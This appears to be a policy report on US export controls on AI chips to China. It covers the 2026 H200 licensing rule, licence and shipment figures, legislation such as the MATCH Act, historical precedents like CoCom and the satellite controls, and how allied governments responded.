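On 15 January 2026 BIS switched to case-by-case review for exports of some chips from the United States to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have drawn the limits just above it. Nvidia's GB300, with a TPP of 60,000, far exceeds the TPP limit.

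The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must meet several conditions.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or provide |
|---|---|
| American supply | The exports will not delay any order for use in the United States or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users |
| Volume | Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States |
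| Testing | An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test a sample from each shipment there before export |
| Security | The buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access |
| Remote users | A list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are |
| Other controls | The sale does not breach the restrictions on military and other prohibited users |

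An exporter that neither provides the certification nor commits to providing it before shipment is back under the presumption of denial. Providing the certification does not guarantee approval.

The volume cap applies to each product across all Chinese buyers. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Nvidia could not use this route to sell another chip made only for China, like the H20, because its allowance would be zero. The cap also tightens with time, because the American total stops growing once American customers move to newer chips.

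BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports, including shipments to China from other countries, for transfers within China, and for companies elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. For example, Tencent could get case-by-case review for H200s going from California to its data centre in Shenzhen, but not for the same chips going to its own data centre in Malaysia. This is hard to explain on security grounds alone, since American officials could probably check servers more easily in Malaysia than in Shenzhen.

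### Licences granted and chips delivered

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total, which is 26% of the number requested. Some of the remaining 74% may have been pending or withdrawn rather than refused.

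Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, together 31% of the approved chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so being listed does not prove that officials ignored a warning.

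Other details raise more doubt about the review. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called them suspected "smuggling fronts". It isn't clear whether BIS approved the sales involving them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

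Nvidia replied that the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took the approval of one chip in four as a sign that officials were not approving everything. That rate is reasonable evidence that volume was limited, but it is little evidence of how carefully BIS checked the buyers.

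Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases and required its own import approvals. The committee's records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By late August the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), but most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong would meet that condition and still count as China under the US rule, but chips sent to a data centre in Malaysia would face the presumption of denial.

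In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. If the chips sold for $25,000 to $30,000 each, that was 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, but not why or for how long. Chinese companies therefore received few chips for most of 2026, even though the US had loosened its policy.

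### Why the government takes its share as an import tariff

The 15% payment on the H20 had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licences, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The government may charge exporters for services, but the charge has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue looks much more like that tax than like a charge for processing an application.

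The administration could have argued that the constitutional ban covers only goods "exported from any State", whereas H20s could go straight from Asian factories to China. But that argument doesn't address the ban on licence fees. The administration could also have called the payment voluntary, but that is hard to believe if companies could not get a licence without agreeing to pay.

A tariff on imports has a firmer legal basis. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in January 2026 Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. He exempted several uses, including American data centres. The H200s for China therefore go from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the tariff, and then to China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News,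 2026) describes this route as a way to collect the 25%.

The January licensing rule closely fits this arrangement. It requires testing in the United States and offers case-by-case review only for exports from there. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. If the customs value equalled the sale price, $2.4 billion of chips would bring in $600 million.

Critics can still argue that a tariff falling mainly on goods in transit to China is effectively an export tax. A court might agree, but someone would have to bring the case, and a company that wants to keep selling has little reason to. The payment also gives the government a financial incentive to grant licences, because refusing one for security reasons now costs the Treasury money. That is a good reason to keep the people who assess the risk separate from those who want the revenue.

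### How quickly a fixed threshold falls behind

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the progress of Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Calculation speed at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, and at 32 bits every 1.67 years. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.29 to 3.41 years. If those rates continue, the growth after *t* years is:

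growth = 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

The table uses 1.43 years for calculation speed and 3.3 years for memory bandwidth.

| Years after BIS sets a limit | Growth in calculation speed | Growth in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 11.3 times | 2.9 times |

A TPP limit therefore becomes outdated much faster than a bandwidth limit, and a rule that uses both becomes unbalanced unless BIS updates them at different rates.

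Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips. They found that the recent policy change could shrink it from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Both ratios fit a newest chip with a TPP of about 56,000, roughly that of Nvidia's B300:

56,000 ÷ 2,368 (H20) ≈ 23.6

56,000 ÷ 15,832 (H200) ≈ 3.54

These ratios probably overstate the difference for training, since they are based on the newest chips' 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the GB300's TPP is 2.5 times the H200's. At a doubling time of 1.43 years, a gap of 2.5 to 3.54 times is roughly 1.9 to 2.6 years of progress. The administration was right that the H200 was behind, but "generations behind" makes the gap sound larger than it was. Chinese buyers can also partly make up for slower chips by using more of them, which is why the volume cap matters.

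Leaving a threshold unchanged causes two problems. Ordinary products start to exceed it. In 2023, for example, the 4,800 limit covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Foreign chips eventually reach the threshold too, and the control then does little more than stop China from buying American chips. BIS can avoid both problems by raising the limit, but every increase gives Chinese companies more computing power.

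How often BIS should revise a threshold depends on the control's purpose. A limit meant to keep China a certain distance behind should rise with the best American chips. The case for raising the limit is much weaker if it is meant to prevent a particular use, such as simulating a nuclear weapon, because that calculation needs the same number of operations however fast the newest chips become. BIS has cited both kinds of aim since 2022, so people who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about whether the January rule was an overdue update or a retreat.

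### Flexible licensing or a ban in law

The pace of progress is a good reason to leave the details to BIS, which can change a number within weeks, while Congress may take years. Licences, unlike a flat ban, also let officials attach conditions such as testing and volume caps. Huang makes a commercial argument, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. Flexibility also gives a president something to trade in talks with Beijing, though a negotiable control gives China a reason to press for its removal.

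The case for legislation rests on how the executive has used this freedom. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the administration restricted the H20, released it for a payment and then opened the way for a much better chip. Such changes make it harder for companies to plan, and they may make allied governments hesitate to give up sales to China while Washington licenses its own. A ban would also shield officials from lobbying. The risk is that Congress writes a technical threshold into law and doesn't update it, so that it eventually restricts ordinary products.

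The November 2026 rule on remote access raised further doubts about who was in charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Treasury is not one of the four departments that normally decide chip licences. BIS may have been declining responsibility, but its statement doesn't explain why. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports that the Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagreed over chip exports to China. Mollman's *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (2026) reports that some lawmakers have since suggested removing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's authority over export controls. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

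Congress has considered three main bills on chip sales:

- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. The January 2026 rule borrows some of the idea through its certifications on American supply.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the administration notify Congress before licensing AI chips for China and other adversaries, and let Congress block the exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, Roll Call (2026) reports. That version also banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).
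- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, which would help BIS to detect smuggling.

In July 2026 the House passed an annual defence bill that included the AI OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. By then the ban on Blackwell-class chips had shrunk to at least 18 months.

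The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that it draws on all three bills. The text was not yet law on 9 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip provisions have a much better chance of passing than they would alone.

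An 18-month ban would partly solve the problem of outdated thresholds, because Congress would have to reconsider it when it expired. At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chips become about twice as fast in that time. The power to block individual sales may be weaker than it sounds. Bloomberg Government compares it to congressional review of arms sales, where a president can veto a resolution of disapproval and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. The notification requirement could matter more, because lawmakers would learn who the buyers were before the chips left. In 2026 the public saw the licensing records only in November, six months after the period they covered.

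## How long did earlier export controls of this kind last?

The controls on AI chips had been in place for four years by October 2026. Earlier American attempts to keep technology from rival states lasted from five months to 45 years.

| Control | In force | Why it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom's list of technology for the Soviet bloc | 1949 to 1994 | The Cold War ended, and members disagreed about which countries to control |
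| Ban on European supplies for the Siberian gas pipeline | June to November 1982 | European governments backed their companies against it |
| Commercial satellites as munitions | 1999 to 2014 | American companies complained of lost sales, and Congress allowed a relaxation that left out China |
| Speed limits on exported computers | Raised repeatedly from 1994 | Ordinary computers overtook them |
| Limits on encryption strength | Mostly lifted in January 2000 | Foreign companies sold equivalent products |

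### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members, 16 by 1987, kept a common list of goods and technology, and each government issued its own licences. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could block it. An American company that gave up an order therefore had some assurance that a West German or Japanese rival would not get it.

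Companies still cheated. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, arranged to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Smoother propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. A case study by King's College London says Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987 that lawyers hired by the parent company had found that Toshiba Machine's top managers knowingly authorised the $17 million sale.

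Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Restricted goods also got through via neutral Austria. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, says that there were about a hundred front companies there and that Austria tightened its controls under American pressure.

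Members of Congress wanted mandatory sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg. The Reagan administration argued that such sanctions would leave it less room to negotiate better controls, and it worked with Japan and Norway to strengthen theirs, according to a government paper released by the CIA. CoCom lasted another seven years after the scandal and closed in 1994, when its members no longer shared an enemy.

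McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, judge that CoCom worked, because the Soviet bloc's technology was found to be in a "woeful state" when the bloc collapsed. This is weak evidence, since central planning could have caused much of that backwardness. But it is clear how long CoCom lasted, and that its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is weak. Wassenaar members consult and report, but none can veto another's sale, so one country is free to make a sale that another has refused.

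### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 22 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

European governments wanted the gas and the work. The Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded an argument that orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might total $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the decade, enough to make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from complying with the American ban. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors.

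Europe's complaint went beyond the legal objection that goods have no nationality. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) also protested that the ban disrupted existing contracts, and that it covered some American know-how no matter when the European company had acquired it. They pointed out that Washington had used its foreign policy powers, not its national security powers, so it could hardly justify the ban as self-defence. Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, which made it harder to ask Europeans for sacrifices.

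Washington retaliated in August by barring exports of all American products, services and technology to a French company, but Reagan softened the penalties within days (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. softens ban*). On 12 November Reagan (1982) wrote to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that he was lifting the sanctions. The White House presented this as part of an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France promptly dissociated itself from the agreement (The Press, *France remains apart from gasline accord*, 1982). The Soviet Union completed the pipeline about two years later.

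### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

Critics of the chip controls have most reason to cite the satellite case, because companies blamed the satellite rules for creating foreign competitors. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from American companies helped investigate, and a congressional committee concluded that two of the companies had given China help that needed a licence. Congress put satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from 1999.

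The United States controlled satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). American parts remained under ITAR even inside a European satellite, and the State Department would not allow them to go to China. The French company Alcatel therefore began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free" in 2002, and the first went up on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

The American share of the market fell over this period, but the size of the fall depends on the measure. The table uses figures from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

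| US share of | Before the change | 1999 to 2001 | 2002 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996 to 1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994 to 1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994 to 1998) | 66% | 62% |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are probably the best guide. The wider count includes large batches of small satellites that American companies happened to launch in the late 1990s. The revenue figures include government satellites, so they also change with military budgets.

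The survey behind the 2007 study put sales lost to ITAR at $2.35 billion over four years, or $588 million a year. The State Department had refused fewer than 1% of licence applications. Companies mostly lost these sales because the paperwork took too long.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) covered 3,780 organisations, of which 995 used the export control system for space products. About a third of those 995 reported losing a total of $988 million to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012. The annual loss of $247 million to $500 million was lower than in the earlier survey, although this survey reached far more organisations and counted losses from Commerce's rules as well as ITAR.

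Its respondents said that European satellite makers designed out American components by asking local suppliers to copy them, and that the suppliers then sold the copies worldwide, including in the United States. The controls had helped to create foreign competitors, according to 128 respondents, and 336 had avoided exporting ITAR products. Only 19 had moved production or research abroad. These companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame the rules for lost business, but their account of the copying is specific enough to be credible.

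Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes how much the controls mattered. He points out that the American share of revenue recovered to 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied, and that the earlier fall coincided with the dot-com crash. The industry also records revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order, and this lag seriously weakens the usual before-and-after comparison. Just over half of the fall in revenue share had happened by 2001, but customers had ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rule changed. In geostationary orbit, only four points of the ten-point fall came after 2001.

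"ITAR-free" satellites also turned out to be hard to make. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped the label in 2013, SpaceNews reported. The satellites had always contained restricted parts, which the company said American suppliers had been misclassifying since about 2000.

The evidence suggests that the controls had a modest effect on market share and a stronger one on customers' choice of suppliers. The second effect is clearest in China. According to The Space Review, Chinese satellite operators bought from European and Israeli companies instead of American ones after 1999, and China developed its own satellite platform, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

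In November 2014, the US government moved most commercial satellites back under the Commerce Department's export controls. It kept the ban on exports to China, which made the change easier to get through Congress. The restrictions that annoyed allies had lasted 15 years, and the China ban is still in force.

### Computers and encryption

In the 1990s the US government measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 it required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

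Officials responded by raising the limit. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, McLoughlin and Fergusson record a limit of 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996, 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in March 2002. That is a 27-fold increase in about six years:

190,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 27, or 4.8 doublings in 74 months

The limit doubled about every 15 months, slightly faster than Nvidia's data-centre chips have doubled their 16-bit speed. The last increase reportedly came because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached 190,000 MTOPS.

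Congress's auditors objected that the government had justified these increases by what was on sale and had not worked out what an adversary could do with the extra speed. The criticism was fair, since engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. But a stricter limit would not have helped much, because buyers could link many small computers into a cluster, and a congressional committee found Chinese users doing so. The density limit on AI chips is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips in the same way.

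The US government relaxed its encryption controls more completely. Encryption scrambles data with a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. Until 1996 the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possibilities. In 1998 the government allowed 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possibilities, for most destinations. In January 2000 it allowed keys of any length for most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of sponsoring terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

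The encryption controls had more opponents at home and less support abroad than most export controls. American software companies argued that it made no sense to develop one product for home and a weaker one for export. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* notes that online commerce needed strong encryption and that foreign producers already sold comparable products under looser rules. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

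### Why some controls lasted

Allied consent best explains why CoCom outlasted the pipeline ban. Both required European companies to give up Soviet orders, but CoCom's members had agreed to the list of controlled goods in advance and could refuse to extend it, whereas Reagan imposed the pipeline ban on contracts that European governments had already approved. CoCom also survived worse evasion than the pipeline ban faced, because the Japanese and Norwegian governments treated the Toshiba sale as a breach of their own rules.

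Ordinary technical progress could undermine a control even when the supplier countries had agreed to it. In 1984 the United States and Japan, home to the main supercomputer makers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. The agreement came under strain in 1993, when the United States raised the limit to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested that this was too loose and raised its own limit only to 1,500. Clusters of cheap processors then made the supercomputer makers less important, so China and others no longer needed to persuade either country to break the agreement.

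Duration is a poor measure of success, though. The satellite control lasted partly because Congress had written it into law, so the Obama administration needed new legislation to relax it. Congress also made computer controls slower to relax by requiring a report and a waiting period before some increases in the performance limits. The chip provisions now in the defence bill could have the same effect.

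### Fewer suppliers, but a much larger customer

Chipmaking equipment is harder to replace than most of what the earlier controls covered. A few capable programmers could write strong encryption, and in the 2007 space survey American companies named 262 competing foreign products. Advanced chipmaking equipment comes from only a handful of companies, so on this count controls on it should last longer than the limits on satellites or encryption did.

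The propeller machines are a closer but less encouraging precedent. Like chipmaking machines, they came from a few specialised companies in allied countries, but four of them were enough to do lasting damage because a factory can use a machine tool for decades. Chipmaking machines also last for many years, so a control that starts late or is soon evaded loses much of its value. AI chips look more like the computers of the 1990s, since newer models soon surpass them and buyers can combine slower ones.

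China's size weakens the comparison with CoCom in the other direction. The Soviet bloc was never a leading customer for Western computer companies. In 2004 even China took only about 3% of American exports of computers and components, and licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to $35 million. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in China were $2.4 billion.

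European governments defied Washington over expected pipeline orders of $10 billion to $15 billion, shared among several countries. That is $500 million to $750 million a quarter, or very roughly $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion in today's prices. One American company now earns about as much in a quarter from selling China an older generation of chips, so a strict and lasting control on chips and equipment is likely to cost far more in total.

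A large market also lets China pay for its own replacements, as it did on a smaller scale with satellites. No body like CoCom now coordinates the supplier countries, and there are so few of them that a decision by the Dutch or Japanese government to resume sales could undo much of the control.

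## How have allies in the chip supply chain responded?

Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the chipmaking equipment that American companies do not, and South Korean and Taiwanese companies run the leading chip factories. All four governments have gone along with some of the American controls, but none has adopted all of them. The MATCH Act, which Congress may pass in December 2026, would set a deadline for equipment-making allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment.

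### Why an ally hesitates to stop selling

Suppose the United States and one ally each sell China $10 billion of similar machines a year. If only one stops, the other picks up $6 billion of the lost orders. Cutting China off is worth $20 billion a year in security to the United States and $4 billion to the ally, but only if both stop. These numbers are invented. The table adds up each country's sales and security benefit in billions of dollars.

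| | Ally keeps selling | Ally stops |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps selling** | US 10, ally 10 | US 16, ally 0 |
| **US stops** | US 0, ally 16 | US 20, ally 4 |

Whatever the United States does, the ally does better by selling, because it gets 10 rather than 0 in one case and 16 rather than 4 in the other. An American government that expects the ally to sell would rather keep selling too. Both therefore sell and end up with a combined 20, when they could have had 24.

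Suppose Washington threatens the ally with a penalty worth $14 billion if it sells after the United States has stopped. Selling then leaves the ally with $2 billion and stopping leaves it with $4 billion, so it stops. Any penalty above $12 billion would have the same effect. But penalties usually also hurt the country that imposes them, and once the ally has made its sales, Washington might prefer not to impose one. The ally may guess this and sell anyway. A law that obliges officials to act by a certain date makes the threat easier to believe.

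Washington could also pay the ally to stop selling. If each country agreed to stop only as long as the other did, an ally that kept selling would get 10, because both would sell, and a payment of a little over 6 would be enough to persuade it to stop. If the United States has already stopped, an ally that keeps selling gets 16, and the payment must be over 12. Washington probably weakened its bargaining position by imposing its own controls in October 2022, before it had an agreement.

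The table applies better to some machines than to others. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research, so it can take sales from them. ASML has no American competitor in advanced lithography. Washington wants its cooperation because a Chinese factory with plenty of etching machines still can't make advanced chips without good lithography.

### What the Netherlands and Japan accepted

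American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. The Netherlands and Japan then wrote their own rules.

| In force from | Government | Equipment that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds, including tools for lithography, etching and deposition |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion machines, and some deposition tools |
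| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection tools |

The Dutch government had already been blocking ASML from sending China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, since 2019. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules single out China, but Japan made exports simpler to 42 favoured destinations that don't include it.

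The 2024 step followed American pressure. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over the two older ASML models if they contained any American content and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The claim would lapse if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. Eleven months later the Dutch government introduced its own controls and took over the licensing. ASML called this a technical change and did not revise its financial forecast, which suggests that the Dutch rule changed which government decided on licences more than it changed what ASML could sell.

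BIS used the same approach on a larger scale in December 2024, when it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries from its new rules on foreign equipment. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

Dutch and Japanese controls still differ from American ones in several ways. The two governments review applications case by case, with no published presumption of denial for China. Their rules also depend mainly on the machine being sold, whereas many American rules depend on the buyer. For example, Applied Materials needs a US licence to sell SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, even an etching machine too ordinary to be on any of the three countries' lists of advanced equipment, because SMIC is on the Entity List. Tokyo Electron can generally ship a similar machine from Japan without a licence. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government has imposed a general ban on its companies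 servicing machines already in China.

### South Korea's changing permissions and Taiwan's own list

South Korea had a different problem, because its companies own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. All three need American equipment and parts, and the US permissions for them have changed repeatedly:

- October 2022: BIS lets the companies go on receiving equipment for a year.
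- October 2023: BIS makes this open-ended by treating the factories as "validated end-users", which can receive approved goods without a separate licence for each shipment.
- August 2025: BIS announces that it will withdraw this status at the end of the year. It says it intends to license what the factories need to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade them.
- December 2025: BIS grants the companies annual licences for 2026.

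A memory factory's equipment may be in use for a decade or more, but with an annual licence its owner has little idea what it will be allowed to install in two years. That uncertainty gives Washington leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix. It also gives both companies a reason to build their next factory outside China, which may be what Washington wants. The drawback is that other governments will have noticed that the open-ended permission Seoul received in return for cooperating lasted less than two and a half years.

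Taiwan went further by listing companies itself. In June 2025 its trade authorities added Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries to a list of 601 organisations that exporters need a Taiwanese permit to supply with strategic goods. TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei under the American rules, though in 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor. The listing matters more for smaller Taiwanese suppliers of materials, equipment and construction services, because it can cover goods that the American rules do not. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that some of these suppliers had helped to build Chinese chip factories linked to Huawei.

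Taiwan values security more highly than most of America's other partners do, because China threatens it with invasion. It would have a reason to keep technology from Huawei even without American pressure.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill would apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to other D:5 countries that the Secretary of State adds.

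The bill has separate rules for machines and for factories. The machine rules cover every DUV immersion machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". BIS used overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below, to decide which of ASML's older models to control. The bill would remove that distinction. It also names certain etching and deposition tools, including some that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. Officials would have to refuse licences to send these machines anywhere in the listed countries.

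The rules for factories are broader. Officials would have to block almost any item within US reach from going to a factory that makes advanced chips, or to any facility of SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong or China's equipment makers. Even an ordinary pump could be covered if it was going to SMIC.

Neither set of rules covers foreign-owned factories that already exist when the bill becomes law. That protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, although the companies would still need their annual licences.

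The timetable runs from the day the bill becomes law:

1. Officials immediately start asking allied governments to adopt the same controls.
2. Within 60 days, they list the machines and factories.
3. Within 150 days, they tighten the controls on American machines. They also certify that every ally making this equipment has equal controls, or name the ones that do not.
4. For the named countries, they extend US controls to the equipment itself, to other goods for the listed factories, and to servicing.

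Officials could postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equal controls. They could later lift the US controls for a country that complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that it had materially weakened its own. The Act would expire after five years.

The bill covers foreign machines that contain any controlled American content. It also applies the foreign direct product rule and the presumption that any chip was made with American tools. ASML would find it very hard to escape all three. The light sources for its DUV machines, for example, come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

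### One ASML machine in Shanghai

Suppose SMIC bought an NXT:1980i in 2021 for a factory in Shanghai that makes older kinds of chips. The sale was legal, and the machine needs regular maintenance.

| What SMIC wants | Rules in December 2026 | House bill as introduced, after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A second machine of the same model | A Dutch licence, decided case by case | Refusal |
| A spare part made in California | A US licence, because SMIC is on the Entity List | Refusal |
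| A visit from a Dutch engineer | Usually no US licence | Refusal |
| Remote troubleshooting from the Netherlands | Usually no US licence, though listed software may need a Dutch one | Refusal, because the bill counts remote help as servicing |

Under the bill, the Dutch government would issue the refusals if it adopted equal controls, and Washington would issue them if the Dutch did not. SMIC would be refused either way, so the Netherlands would have little say over what is refused. An engineer could still visit a machine identical to SMIC's at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi.

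The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales, because it affects machines that China has already bought. SMIC could train its own engineers, take parts from spare machines or hire Chinese repair companies, and it has had years to prepare. Its machines would probably not stop at once, but they would break down more often and produce more faulty chips. It is hard to say how quickly this would happen.

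### How the versions differ

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a less strict version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee meeting on 22 April.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
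|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest date for US action | Day 240 | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Licences for equipment | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Denied | Denied | Licence needed, no set presumption |
| DUV immersion machines | All, by name | All, by name | Covered through entries in the US control list |
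| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

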